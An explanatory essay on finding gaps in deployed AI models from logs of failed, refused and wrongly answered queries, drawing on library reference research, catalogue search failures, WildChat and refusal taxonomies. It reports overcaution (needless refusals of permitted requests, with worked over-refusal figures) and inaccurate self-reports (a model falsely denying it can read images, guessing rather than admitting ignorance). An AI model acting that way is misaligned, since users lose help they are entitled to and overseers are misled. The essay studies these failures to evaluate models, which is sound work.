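# Using unanswered and failed user queries to find gaps in deployed AI models

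## How a need becomes a recorded query

Companies that offer a public AI model usually keep a record of its conversations with users. In some of these, the model refuses, replies that it does not know, or gives a false or irrelevant answer, and the user rephrases, complains, gives up, or leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. A developer can search the record for such failures to find where the model falls short for its users. Librarians and search engine companies studied their own failed questions long before there were AI models to study, and much of what is known about the method comes from them.

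An *interaction log* is the stored record of what users asked, what the system answered and what users did next. Developers search it for *unmet needs*, which are things people wanted from a system and did not get, whether or not they asked for them. A need changes a good deal before it is recorded in the log as text.

### From the need to the typed words

A man who has slept badly for three weeks might ask a chat assistant, "what are all the possible causes of insomnia?" The man is hypothetical, but his question comes from *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), a study in which fifteen people thought aloud while using a chat assistant to look for health information.

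The standard account of what comes before such a sentence is half a century older. Robert Taylor directed the Center for the Information Sciences at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, and Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels of need:

- The *visceral need* is the actual need before it has any words, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The man is tired and short-tempered, and something about his nights is off.
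- The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head, still ambiguous and rambling. He is not sleeping, and it could be worry, or coffee, or those new tablets.
- The *formalized need* is a rational statement in concrete terms. Could the blood-pressure tablets he started three weeks ago be keeping him awake, and if so, what should he do about it?
- The *compromised need* is the question as the person puts it to the system, recast to suit what they expect the system to deliver. In Taylor's library that meant thinking in terms of books, reports and tables. The man expects something like an encyclopedia, so he asks an encyclopedia question.

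Taylor meant these only as convenient points along a continuum, but only the last one reaches a log. By then the query no longer includes the tablets, the date the user started them, or the decision he has to make.

Taylor's scheme is a standard part of library training. Tyckoson (2015), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries: A Timeless Topic in a Timeless Article*, counted more than 1,000 citations of it in Google Scholar and wrote that Taylor built the levels from interviews and students' search diaries. This seems to be wrong. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, traced the levels to Taylor's earlier work, which credits them partly to another author, and Taylor's own article presents them before discussing the interviews. The levels are therefore better cited as a useful way of thinking about questions than as a finding.

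Ramesh and colleagues observed something like the last step. Eight of their fifteen participants said the blank input box left them unsure how to word a request or how much to disclose. Eleven had trouble describing a bodily sensation in a way the assistant would interpret as they intended. Four asked only broad, impersonal questions to avoid revealing anything about themselves, and so gave up the chance of a personalized answer. The study was small, and participants were acting out fictional illnesses in front of a researcher, so these counts don't show how common each habit is. They do show that people sometimes leave out part of what they need before typing a query, because they lack the words or out of distrust.

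*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) makes a case, which it acknowledges is speculative, that language models can help at all four levels because a user can start with a vague question and sharpen it in dialogue. But *ConSearcher* (2026) points out that people can work out what they want by browsing a page of search results, whereas those who get a single direct answer need to have worked it out before wording the query. Both points can be true, because dialogue helps only when the user engages in it.

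### What a librarian would have asked

A good reference librarian does not take the opening question at face value. The job, as Taylor saw it, is to work back from the compromised question to the formalized one, sometimes even to the conscious one, and only then to search. Librarians call this conversation the reference interview. Taylor taped sessions of 60 to 90 minutes with specialist librarians and drew from them five things that a librarian finds out:

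1. *The subject.* Does the man have trouble falling asleep, or does he wake at four?
2. *The objective and motivation.* Taylor thought this probably the most critical of the five, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. Ask the man why, and the tablets come up.
3. *The inquirer's background.* What does he know already, and what is his situation? Here that would include his age and his medical history.
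4. *How the question relates to the organisation of the files.* The librarian translates it into the terms of the collection, which might mean looking under the side effects of one drug and ignoring "insomnia" altogether.
5. *What answer he would accept.* He might want a list, a yes or no, or advice to ring a pharmacist, and he might want it tonight.

One request in Taylor's interviews began as a check on whether a certain place existed and turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Library patrons so often start by asking for something other than what they want that one librarian advised being "eternally suspicious". The interviews support the five items only slightly better than anything supports the four levels. Pikas notes that Taylor did not explain how he chose his librarians or analysed the tapes, and in the longer version, his 1967 report *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking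 in Libraries*, Taylor thanks only about ten specialists by name.

A chat assistant could conduct such an interview, since it can ask questions back, but current models do this unevenly. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same tasks on behalf of different simulated users, each played by a language model from a private card of traits and preferences. The health tasks had two separate scores, one for doing what the patient asked and one for covering the points that a proper consultation should look into. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 on the first and 41.0 on the second. In one case, a private, hurried patient and a forthcoming, well-informed one had the same illness. GPT-6 Sol did everything each of them asked, but it covered only 27 per cent of the points with the first patient, against 69 per cent with the second. All 20 models covered more points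 on average with the forthcoming type. Real patients may volunteer more or less than these simulated ones, but the man with the tablets resembles the private patient, and an assistant would probably have given him exactly the list he asked for.

### One sentence, two needs

Now suppose a nursing student revising for an exam types the same sentence. The assistant gives both of them the same dozen causes, with stress and caffeine at the top and certain medicines ninth. The student copies the list and closes the window. The man reads as far as caffeine, decides to give up coffee, and closes the window too. Every line of the answer is correct, but it meets only the student's need.

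The participant who actually typed the sentence was also testing the assistant with what another participant called a "trial question". Several people opened with something they already knew about, to see whether they could trust the assistant before telling it anything personal. A developer who counted that sentence as evidence that users wanted information on insomnia would be wrong about at least one user.

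Web search offers stronger evidence that identical words hide different needs. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) asked Microsoft employees to pick queries that interested them and rate around 40 search results for each according to their own needs. For "cancer", one person wanted treatments and another wanted the star sign. More surprisingly, people who described the same purpose also rated results differently. Three participants searched for "Microsoft", and all three said they wanted information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 were rated relevant by at least one of them, but more than one rating agreed on only six of those 26.

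Teevan and colleagues also scored whole lists of results on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. For "slr digital camera", the same list scored 0.52 for one user and 0.23 for another. A better order for the same results would have scored 0.97 and 0.96, so the low scores were mostly due to poor ranking and only slightly to the users' different tastes. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) found in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* that for some queries, everyone who types the words is looking for the same thing.

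An AI model's answer can pass an objective test and still leave some of the user's needs unmet. Deng and colleagues looked at 4,594 coding conversations with simulated users in which the finished program passed its tests. In 43.8 per cent of them, the assistant left at least one need that the user had expressed, such as a plain explanation, partly or wholly unmet. The figure was 22.3 per cent for a simulated professional who liked detailed, typed code and 66.7 per cent for one who wanted plain language.

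### What reaches the log

The two log entries for the insomnia question each hold a time, an identifier, the same sentence and the same list, and nothing follows either entry. *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2014), a guide by researchers at Microsoft and Google, lists the minimum that a web service should record about an event: when it happened, what kind of event it was, which session it belonged to and, if an experiment was running, which version of the system the user saw. A *session* is a run of queries or messages by one user, which analysts usually close after a set period of inactivity. None of the recorded fields holds the user's purpose or satisfaction.

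Some events never reach the server, such as when a browser goes back to a page by showing a saved copy. Identifiers are unreliable too, because several people may share a browser and one person may use several devices. If the man uses his phone the next morning to finally ask about his tablets, the log may well show a new user with an unrelated question.

Users leave some evidence of what they thought. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives deliberately, such as a rating or a thumbs-down. An *implicit signal* is behaviour from which an analyst infers a judgement, such as a click, a long pause on a page or a second attempt at the same question. Logs contain little explicit feedback but many implicit signals. Dumais and colleagues argue that this volume can make up for the imprecision of the signals, because random errors even out over many observations. This works only if the errors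 are random. Teevan and colleagues compared clicks with people's explicit ratings and found that the top two results drew many more clicks than their relevance warranted, while the ninth and tenth drew fewer. Collecting more clicks would not remove this bias. Likewise, more records of closed windows will not distinguish the student from the man, who has not noticed that anything went wrong.

Most conversation logs are private, so outside researchers rely heavily on one public collection, *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to two online chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models, to people who agreed to let their conversations be collected and released. They released 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024.

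Even there, the "conversations" are partly reconstructed. The service stored about 2.7 million separate exchanges, and Zhao and colleagues joined those whose text, internet addresses and browser details matched. About 59 per cent of the resulting conversations contain only one exchange, so they include no follow-up in which a user could clarify a vague question. A later, larger release needs more care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in that release's daily traffic and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the traffic that does not look like conversation.

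### From a log entry to a verdict on the model

Even if a developer somehow learns that the man left with the wrong idea, it may be unclear what was wrong with the model. A *capability gap* means the model cannot do what the user asked, even when it tries. *Misalignment* means the model acts against what its user or developer intends, although it could have acted otherwise. If the model had no information about the side effects of his tablets, that is a capability gap. If it could have asked about his medicines, and its developer wanted it to, but it produced a quick list anyway, that looks more like misalignment. Arguably it was neither, since he asked for causes and got them.

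Deng and colleagues describe a clearer example. A simulated traveller asked to keep the choice of a rental car provisional, but Google's Gemini 3.7 recorded the choice anyway. It got full marks for completing the task and none for meeting the traveller's needs. Waiting to record a choice takes little skill, so it seems unlikely that the model lacked the ability, though a single conversation cannot rule out that it lost track of the request.

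Nobody can read a million conversations this closely, so researchers use an *AI judge*, a model that reads conversations and labels what went wrong in them. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used one on 100,000 WildChat conversations. To check the method, it compared two judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a sample of 10,000. The judges agreed on whether a conversation had failed, and whether the user had shown it, in 86 per cent of cases when they read the transcripts and 94 per cent when they read only a short report of signals that models had tagged beforehand. Some of that increase may come from giving both judges the same report. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, and neither had any information about the tablets.

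Judges flag some good conversations and miss some bad ones. If 100 out of 1,000 conversations failed, the *prevalence* of failure, meaning the share of all interactions in which a given failure occurs, is 10 per cent. If the judge flags 80 conversations and is right about 60 of them, its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of the real failures that it caught, is 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent.

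Precision also depends on how common failures are. Suppose the model improves until only 10 conversations in 1,000 fail, while the judge stays the same. The judge still catches 60 per cent of failures, which is now 6 conversations, and still wrongly flags one good conversation in 45, which is 22. Only 6 of its 28 flags are now correct, so precision has fallen from 75 per cent to about 21 per cent.

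Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to look for failures among the conversations that the judge did not flag. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem when they ran two detectors of toxic language over WildChat. One flagged 8.12 per cent of user messages and the other 6.05 per cent, but only 3.73 per cent were flagged by both. When the researchers read messages that only one detector had flagged, they found that most were toxic. If every flag was correct, the second detector found at most 58 per cent of the toxic messages. Relying on users to object would give far lower recall, since by Potts and Sudhof's count only 12 per cent of failures were plainly visible in how the user reacted.

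Any trace, whether a refusal, a complaint or a silent exit, raises three questions: does it show a failure, does it show the cause, and whose failures does it leave out? The trace of the insomnia question is poor evidence on all three. A closed window is as consistent with the student's success as with the man's failure. A complaint from him would have shown that the model failed, but not whether it lacked the knowledge or just never asked. The log also omits anyone who looked at the blank box, could not think how to begin and rang a pharmacist instead. Taylor noted that people make a similar choice between a colleague, their own files and the library before any librarian hears the question, and that ease of access sways them more than the quality of what they might find.

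## Unanswered and wrongly answered questions at the library reference desk

If a reference librarian admits they can't find an answer, both they and the person asking know the question is still open, and either could write it down. But when the librarian gives a wrong answer in good faith, both think the question is settled. A library's list of unanswered questions will therefore include the admitted failures but miss the wrong answers, even if the staff are conscientious. Library researchers have argued for decades about how much this matters.

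### What librarians wrote down

In April 1941, librarians in thirteen libraries, most of them around Chicago, filled in a form for each question they had time to record. The form had spaces for what the patron asked for, the exact question, the patron's occupation and the books the librarian used. It also had a space for whether the librarian had answered the question satisfactorily and, if not, why. Dorothy Cole (1946), in *Some Characteristics of Reference Work*, analysed 1,026 questions, including some from a single day at the St. Louis Public Library. About 4 per cent of the questions in public libraries went unanswered or only partly answered. The figure was 9 per cent in college and university libraries and 12 per cent in special libraries, which serve one field such as business or technology.

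The librarians' most frequent reasons for leaving questions unanswered were that the library did not have the material, that the material was too recent to be in print, and that the question was outside the library's scope. All of these reasons concern the collection. No librarian reported giving a wrong answer, since one who knew the answer was wrong would have kept looking.

The form also let Cole compare what patrons requested with what they wanted. One student asked for reports of the Bureau of Standards but needed a method for analysing part-wool samples, which the librarian found through *Chemical Abstracts*. In academic libraries, 45 readers, nearly 21 per cent, had asked for something other than what they needed, most often by naming a large subject when they wanted one aspect of it. The figure was nearly 11 per cent in special libraries, but in public libraries it was only 5 readers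 out of 467. Public library patrons may have been unusually clear, or public librarians may have taken questions at face value more often, since a librarian can only record a mismatch after discovering it, usually in a reference interview. If the librarians did miss mismatches, some of their supposedly satisfactory answers didn't address what the patron needed.

The staff also didn't record questions when they were busy, which probably makes Cole's percentages too favorable to the libraries. Charles Bunge, a library researcher, later collected data on some 11,000 questions. His chapter in *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (Allen, 1991) shows that patrons were less likely to report success when the librarian was busy, by about 6 percentage points in public libraries and 5 in academic ones. If the same was true in 1941, the unrecorded questions were answered less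 successfully than the recorded ones.

### Questions with known answers

Wrong answers can only be identified by someone who knows the correct ones, so in *unobtrusive testing*, researchers send people who pose as ordinary users, called proxies, to ask questions that the researchers have already answered. The staff do not know which questions are tests.

Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, reviewed the best-known study, which Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in 1986. They wrote 15 questions asking for facts or details of publications, all answerable from United States government documents. They chose 26 public and academic libraries that received those documents under a federal programme, so that no library could fail because it lacked the material. Over four months, trained graduate students put seven of the questions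 to reference librarians and eight to government documents specialists in each library. Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62 per cent. The specialists did only slightly better than the reference librarians, at 65 per cent against 59.

The 149 failures are more interesting than the headline figure. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, gives the counts:

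- In 96 cases the librarian supplied wrong data.
- In 30 cases the librarian said "don't know" and did not refer the proxy to anyone else.
- In 23 cases the librarian wrongly claimed that the library did not own a source with the answer.

If these librarians had been filling in Cole's form, they would presumably have recorded 53 questions as unanswered, about 14 per cent of the total and not far from Cole's figure for special libraries. They would have recorded the 96 wrong answers, about a quarter of the total, as successes. For 23 of the 53 unanswered questions, they would have wrongly explained that the library did not have the material. Cole's librarians often gave that explanation, and nobody checked how often it was true.

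That two-to-one ratio of wrong answers to admitted failures should not be taken as typical. Thomas Childers, who helped to introduce the method to libraries, reviewed more than sixty such studies for Allen's volume and concluded that relatively few answers were wrong. He thought the main failure was that staff turned questions away. A large test in Maryland in 1983, in which proxies put 40 questions to each of 60 library outlets, fits his account better. Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* reports that 5.7 per cent of the 2,400 responses were incorrect answers. In 5.0 per cent, the proxy got neither an answer nor directions, and in another 7.3 per cent, the staff had no answer and sent the proxy to look outside the library.

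Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a wrong answer. *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library* (Elzy, Nourie and colleagues, 1991) reports on 190 test encounters with 19 librarians at Illinois State University. Only 10 ended in an incorrect answer and 18 in no answer, but in another 26 the librarian sent the student to an unsuitable source, place or colleague. Like the students given incorrect answers, these students left thinking they had been helped, and the librarian had no reason to record a failure. If these referrals are counted as wrong answers, unnoticed failures outnumbered admitted ones by two to one here as well (36 to 18).

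Keeping the test secret seems to matter less than using questions with known answers. Weech and Goldhor (1982), in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*, found that librarians did better when they knew about the test. The difference was statistically significant, though Childers describes it as small. *Success in answering reference questions* (1987), by Benham and Powell, reports two studies in which librarians knew they were being tested and still scored in much the same range as librarians who did not know.

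### Patrons who would come back

Patrons themselves judge reference service much more favorably. For two weeks in the autumn of 1993, a graduate student stood behind the reference desk at the University at Albany's library and handed people a form as they finished. Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, got back 100 usable forms from 111. Ninety-nine patrons were willing to return to the same librarian for help, and 94 said they had received a satisfactory answer. Five of the other six were still "very satisfied" with the librarian, and some of them explained that the information was unavailable. They may have been right, but Hernon and McClure's proxies were told much the same thing 23 times in libraries that had the documents.

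The librarians at Albany knew about the survey, and it missed anyone who left before the student could approach them. A more serious problem is that nobody checked the answers. People ask a librarian because they don't know something, so they are in a poor position to judge the answer. An Albany student who left with the wrong population figure would be one of the 94.

So the three sets of results don't contradict each other. Imagine a library where 100 people ask a question. The librarian gives 65 of them the right answer and 25 a wrong one, and tells the other 10 that she couldn't find an answer. Her own record shows 10 failures, while a researcher who knows the correct answers counts 35. If she was patient and friendly, a survey at the door may find one or two people who would not come back.

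We cannot subtract Hernon and McClure's 62 per cent from Jardine's 99 and conclude that 37 per cent of patrons leave both happy and misinformed, because the two studies involved different kinds of requests and measured different things. The Albany patrons mostly wanted guidance with research at one university, whereas Hernon and McClure's proxies wanted particular facts from government documents in 26 libraries. Nobody knows how many of the Albany patrons were misinformed or how many of the proxies would have gone back.

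Subtraction does work when both measurements come from the same encounters. Childers cites a 1987 study by Patsy Hansel in which proxies received correct answers 75 per cent of the time but were ready to recommend the library 97 per cent of the time. Of every 100 encounters, 25 failed and at most 3 of those left the proxy unwilling to recommend the library, so in at least 22 the proxy did not get a correct answer but would still recommend it. The proxies were not real patrons, but this is the most direct evidence here that a satisfaction survey can miss most of the failures.

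The encounters at Illinois State support the same conclusion. Elzy and colleagues scored each answer for accuracy, while the students who had asked the question rated the librarian's manner. The correlation was 0.25, so one score accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Students gave higher ratings to librarians who spent at least four minutes with them, but the extra time did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

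Bunge had the librarian and the patron each fill in a form about the same question. Librarians in 42 public libraries thought they had found the answer 72 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of patrons said they had got just what they wanted and were completely satisfied. The figures for 48 academic libraries were 68 and 56 per cent. Much of this gap comes from the strict definition of success, because adding the patrons who got approximately what they wanted raises the patron figure for public libraries to 71 per cent. Although these averages nearly match, librarians and patrons agreed about whether a given question had been a success, a partial success or a failure only about two-thirds of the time.

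Bunge also explains that librarians' own records tend to overstate success because librarians find it hard to write "not answered" after making their best effort and finding something at least partly relevant. He recommends adding "partly answered" and "don't know" to the form, along with a space for the reason, because both librarians and patrons admit more failures when they don't have to choose between yes and no.

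### The argument over the "55 percent rule"

Hernon and McClure combined their result with those of earlier tests, which ranged from 50 to 62 per cent, into a rule that librarians correctly answer about 55 per cent of factual and bibliographic questions. They asked whether a service that performed so poorly deserved its staff and money. Librarians responded "first with shock, then with denial" (quoted in Tewell), though some of their objections were good.

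Andrew Hubbertz argued in 2005 that the tests produce middling scores by design. *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton University blog for librarians, summarises his case. A researcher who wants to compare libraries leaves out questions that every library gets right or every library gets wrong, because they don't help distinguish between libraries. Suppose that every library can answer 10 of 30 questions, no library can answer another 10, and about half can answer each of the rest. The researcher keeps only the last 10, and the average score on those will be about 50 per cent however good or bad the service is. Hubbertz concluded that such tests can rank libraries if they all get the same questions, but cannot measure the overall quality of reference service.

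This objection seems right, and it means the rule can't be used to estimate how often librarians are correct. It weakens the finding about wrong answers less. Regardless of how the researchers chose their questions, librarians gave out wrong data 96 times in libraries that held the right data, and no record kept at the desk would have shown these errors.

Whitlatch objected that the test questions do not resemble what people ask. She sampled every fifth question in five Californian academic libraries and obtained matching forms from librarian and user for 257 of them. Only 11.3 per cent of the questions were factual, and another 18.0 per cent were about finding a particular publication. The remaining 70.7 per cent were requests for material on a subject or for help in using the library's sources. The proxies also differed from real users, because they had no use for the answer and their instructions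 kept them from suggesting sources or pressing for a referral. Real users who told the librarian how the search was going were more likely to find what they needed, so passive proxies may have lowered the scores.

One reply is that the rule, as originally worded, covers only factual and bibliographic questions. Hernon and McClure added that these are among the easier kinds, which would make the low scores more worrying. Whitlatch had evidence against their being easier, since the librarians in her study reported that factual questions involved less familiar subjects and less frequently used sources. But her results do not suggest that the tests missed a great deal of excellent service on other kinds of questions. Of the users with subject or instructional questions, 63 per cent said they had found everything they needed and another 33 per cent had found some of it.

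The accuracy rate also depends on how responses are scored. The Maryland researchers counted a response as correct only if the proxy received the correct answer, which gave 55 per cent. Dudak rescored the same 2,400 responses and got 80.7 per cent by also counting those in which staff named a source that contained the answer, gave directions that led to it, or sent the proxy to look outside the library. It is reasonable for a librarian to point a student to the right book, but it is harder to see why a person sent elsewhere without an answer should count as correctly answered. Without those cases, Dudak's figure would be about 73 per cent.

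Joan Durrance doubted that accuracy should be the main measure. She proposed asking whether the person would return to the same librarian, arguing that this avoids the limitations of accuracy and covers the whole encounter. Jardine borrowed the question from her. When Durrance put it to library students posing as patrons, 60 to 64 per cent said yes, compared with 99 per cent of the real patrons at Albany. The two groups visited different libraries, and the students had also been taught to look critically at how a librarian works and had no reason to feel grateful. Bidwell (2007), in *Voices from the Other Side*, notes that several researchers attributed the glowing results of early library surveys to gratitude.

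Gremmels and Lehmann (2007) answer Durrance most plainly in *Assessment of Student Learning from Reference Service*: "wrong answers are still wrong, even from a likeable librarian." Willingness to return is worth knowing, because accurate answers can't help a patron who never comes back, but it cannot replace checking the answer.

### Checking real questions

Researchers can avoid artificial questions by taking real ones from the record and having somebody else check the answers. Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske did this in 2005 with 419 questions from the University of Maryland's online chat service, and judged 91.72 per cent of the answers correct. *Alternatives to Deception* presents their study as a better and more honest method than sending in impostors, who lie to librarians and waste their time. But 41 per cent of the chat questions were about the library's policies and procedures, which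 its own staff ought to know, and only 3 per cent were classed as research questions. The high score may therefore be due more to easy questions than to the method.

For harder questions, the checkers need to be experts. Childers describes an evaluation in which a national panel judged the answers that California's top reference service had given to a random sample of questions passed up by local libraries. The sample covered the full range of what people asked. However, experts could disagree about the answers to ambiguous questions, a problem that a test with a fixed answer key avoids.

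An AI developer can use both methods, and planted questions are easier for the developer because they don't take up a librarian's time. The same objections apply, however. A developer who drops every test question that all models get right, or that none does, will end up with a middling score that is a poor measure of how often users get a good answer. Checking a random sample of logged answers gives a better estimate, as long as the checker can work out the truth without relying on the model's answer or on the user's reaction, such as a thumbs-up, which has the same weakness as Jardine's form.

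### Choosing books and lessons from the record

Recorded questions are useful for planning, even though they are a flawed measure of quality. Cole thought that trends in them could help a library decide what to buy and could keep library schools' teaching realistic. *Reference Question Data Mining* describes a later attempt to use recorded questions for planning, at a small university in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Libraries often log only the type of question, such as "directional" or "research", but the staff there spent six months recording what each question was about and which class it came from. The researchers sorted the questions to find patterns in how people used the collection, and the librarians responsible for buying books and for teaching used their report to plan purchases, study guides and lessons.

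For this purpose it matters little whether the librarian answered correctly. If forty students from one biology class ask for the same kind of article, the library has a good reason to write a guide, even if librarians helped every one of them. Gremmels and Lehmann checked on teaching more directly. At the reference desk of Wartburg College in Iowa, they asked librarians what they had meant to teach in each encounter and asked students what they had learned. Nearly all the students said they had learned something, and about two-thirds of the time they connected it with what librarians had taught in class. Some of the paired answers barely matched. One librarian had been teaching a student to use two business databases, but the student reported hearing about companies on websites that the college recommended.

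Buying books is riskier when the library relies on librarians' reasons for failing to answer questions. If staff write "not in the library" about a book that is on the shelf, the library may buy a second copy and the next patron may still not get the book. Planted questions can expose such errors because the researchers already know the book is there. At Illinois State, planted questions showed that staff on one floor tended to avoid helping people who needed one of the library's auxiliary collections.

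## Empty results, refusals and admissions of ignorance

Librarians are reluctant to write "not answered" on a form after doing their best. A computerised catalogue avoids this problem because it records how many items each search found. A search that finds nothing is called a *zero-result query*. These queries are probably the easiest kind of failure to collect, and libraries that began counting them found a great many.

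### Searches that find nothing

At Vanderbilt University, 32 per cent of catalogue searches in 1989–90 found no item. Getz (1992), who directed the university's libraries, put the total at more than 300,000 empty searches in a year. The University of California's catalogue had the same rate in November 1992. Moulaison found that a third of searches in one college's catalogue in March 2007 returned nothing.

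Researchers also studied why searches failed. *Analysis of Search Failures in Document Retrieval Systems*, a review of this work, cites studies of catalogue users' errors from as early as 1984. They include Thomas Peters's *When Smart People Fail* (1989), which found that about 40 per cent of searches failed in the catalogue of the University of Missouri–Kansas City. Peters attributed 39.1 per cent of these failures to searches for items that were not in the database and 20.8 per cent to misspellings and typing errors.

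The librarians in Cole's study had also blamed missing material more than anything else. But in Kansas City, buying a book for every empty search would have been a mistake more often than not. Even the 156 are only probable cases of missing material, since a half-remembered title can look like one the library lacks.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that question marks were causing some searches to fail. Its analysts track the *zero results rate*, the share of searches that return nothing. In May 2016, they used two statistical methods to find which features of a query best predicted an empty result. The strongest predictor was a question mark, according to their report *Query Features and Search Performance*. Wikipedia's search engine treated the question mark as a *wildcard*, a symbol that stands for some other character, so a search for "how old is the moon?" could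 look for "moons" instead of "moon". As a result, a query with a question mark could return nothing even when Wikipedia had the article. Trey Jones, a software engineer at the foundation, looked through queries with question marks and found none that were obviously meant as wildcards, except perhaps a few made up entirely of question marks. The foundation started removing question marks before running the search.

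Jones also recommended removing the quotation marks from queries that performed poorly and running them again. This was easy to do, but the effect was small and many of the new results were not very good. So a search engine can lower its zero results rate by matching more loosely, but some users will then get a poor list instead of an empty one, and their searches will no longer count as failures even though they didn't get what they wanted. Getz had also warned against treating every search that returns results as a success, calling it naive to conclude that the catalogue satisfied people in the remaining 68 per cent of searches.

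Some of the queries may not have come from people. Jones went through collections of more than 10,000 empty searches from individual Wikipedias. On the Italian Wikipedia, many were phrases with underscores instead of spaces. On the German one, a few hundred joined wildcards with "OR", apparently to catch different word endings. Few people type like that, so software probably sent many of them. A list of possible causes of empty searches on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, includes spurious calls from software that does not identify itself as automated. It also includes searches in the wrong language, typing with the wrong keyboard layout, and requests for restaurant hours or food delivery, which are real needs that an encyclopedia shouldn't try to meet. If one program sends the same failed query 5,000 times, a simple tally will put it at the top of the list of missing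 articles.

Searches that return no results seem to be better at exposing faults in the search box than gaps in the content behind it. A reviewer on Wikimedia Phabricator who read through abandoned searches, in which the user clicked on nothing, thought they were a better source of ideas for new articles than searches with no results.

### Why a language model rarely returns nothing

A catalogue search compares a query with a fixed set of records and may find no match. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text at each step, so it always has one to choose, however obscure the question. Unless there is a technical fault or a filter blocks the reply, the user gets fluent sentences. "I don't know" is only one of the many replies the model could produce, and training has to make it likely when the model can't answer correctly.

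Many tests of AI models have rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, argued that giving marks for correct answers without deducting any for wrong ones encourages developers to make models that attempt every question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The same 10 per cent guess then loses 0.8 points on average.

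Developers can also give AI agents an explicit way to give up. One of the tests described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets agents long office projects and gives them a tool for abandoning a task. The agent must briefly state a reason, such as a missing file that it needs, and its instructions forbid using the tool just because a task is difficult. This is similar to Cole's form, which has a space for why a question went unanswered. A deployed agent with such a tool would leave a clear list of abandoned tasks, which is much easier to search than ordinary prose. The agent's stated reasons could still be wrong, just as a librarian's "not in the library" could be.

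### What a refusal can mean

Consider again the man who sleeps badly and has started taking blood-pressure tablets. As he goes on using the assistant, he could get five kinds of reply that a developer ought to tell apart:

- A *policy refusal*. He asks for a letter in his doctor's name requesting stronger sleeping pills, and the model declines because its developer does not allow forgery.
- A *correct statement of inability*. He asks the model to phone his pharmacy. It has no means of making calls, and it replies that it cannot.
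- A *false denial*. He uploads a photograph of the label on the tablets, and the model replies that it cannot read images, although it can.
- An *abstention*. He asks what share of patients in the drug's trials had trouble sleeping, and the model replies that it does not know.
- A *guess*. He asks the same question and the model replies "about 8 per cent", without knowing the figure.

Searching the log for phrases like "I can't" or "I don't know" would find the first four replies but miss the guess. Those four would still need sorting, because each kind of reply calls for a different remedy. The refusal to forge a letter should be left as it is. A developer might respond to the request for a phone call by adding a calling feature, but the photograph doesn't call for a new feature because the model already has that ability.

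von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, took a first step towards such sorting. They divided refusals into those where the model *should not* comply, mostly for reasons of safety, and those where it *cannot*, for example because it lacks the information or cannot handle the type of file. Earlier schemes had concentrated on the first group. Theirs has 16 categories, and a single reply can belong to several. They labelled over 8,600 examples by hand and trained classifiers to label more automatically. Their examples came from public datasets used to train models, so the proportions would not show how often real users meet each kind of refusal.

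It can be difficult to decide whether a reply is a refusal. For example, a model might explain the side effects of a user's tablets but decline to say whether he should stop taking them. Von Recum and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the share of human annotators who call it one reaches a chosen threshold. They used four annotators for part of their data. If two of the four call the reply about the tablets a refusal, it counts as one at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 75 per cent. Two developers with identical logs could therefore report different numbers of refusals if they chose different thresholds.

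The larger limitation is that the classifier gets the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's reply, but no independent information about what the model can do. It would therefore tend to group the false denial about the photograph with the true statement about the phone call. It would just as easily have missed the errors of the 23 librarians who wrongly told Hernon and McClure's testers that the library lacked a source. To catch a false denial, the developer has to try the task again, perhaps with the same photograph and a plainer request. If the model then reads the label, the denial was false, but a failure is less conclusive because another wording might still have worked.

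#### Needless refusals

A *needless refusal* occurs when a model declines a request that its developer's policy permits. For example, a man might ask which sleeping pills are dangerous to combine with his tablets and be refused because the question resembles one about overdoses. The wording of such a refusal places it among the "should not" refusals. Von Recum and colleagues deliberately left open which refusals are appropriate, because the answer depends on ethics, law and culture. Someone who knows the policy has to read the request and decide whether the refusal was needless.

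The share of refusals that are needless is also a poor measure of how overcautious a model is. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 200 ask for something forbidden. The model refuses 180 of those and 98 of the 9,800 permitted requests. Of its 278 refusals, 35 per cent are needless, even though it refused only 1 per cent of permitted requests. Like an AI judge's precision, the needless share also changes with the mix of conversations. If forbidden requests doubled to 400 out of 10,000, the same model would produce 360 justified refusals and 96 needless ones, and the share would fall to 21 per cent.

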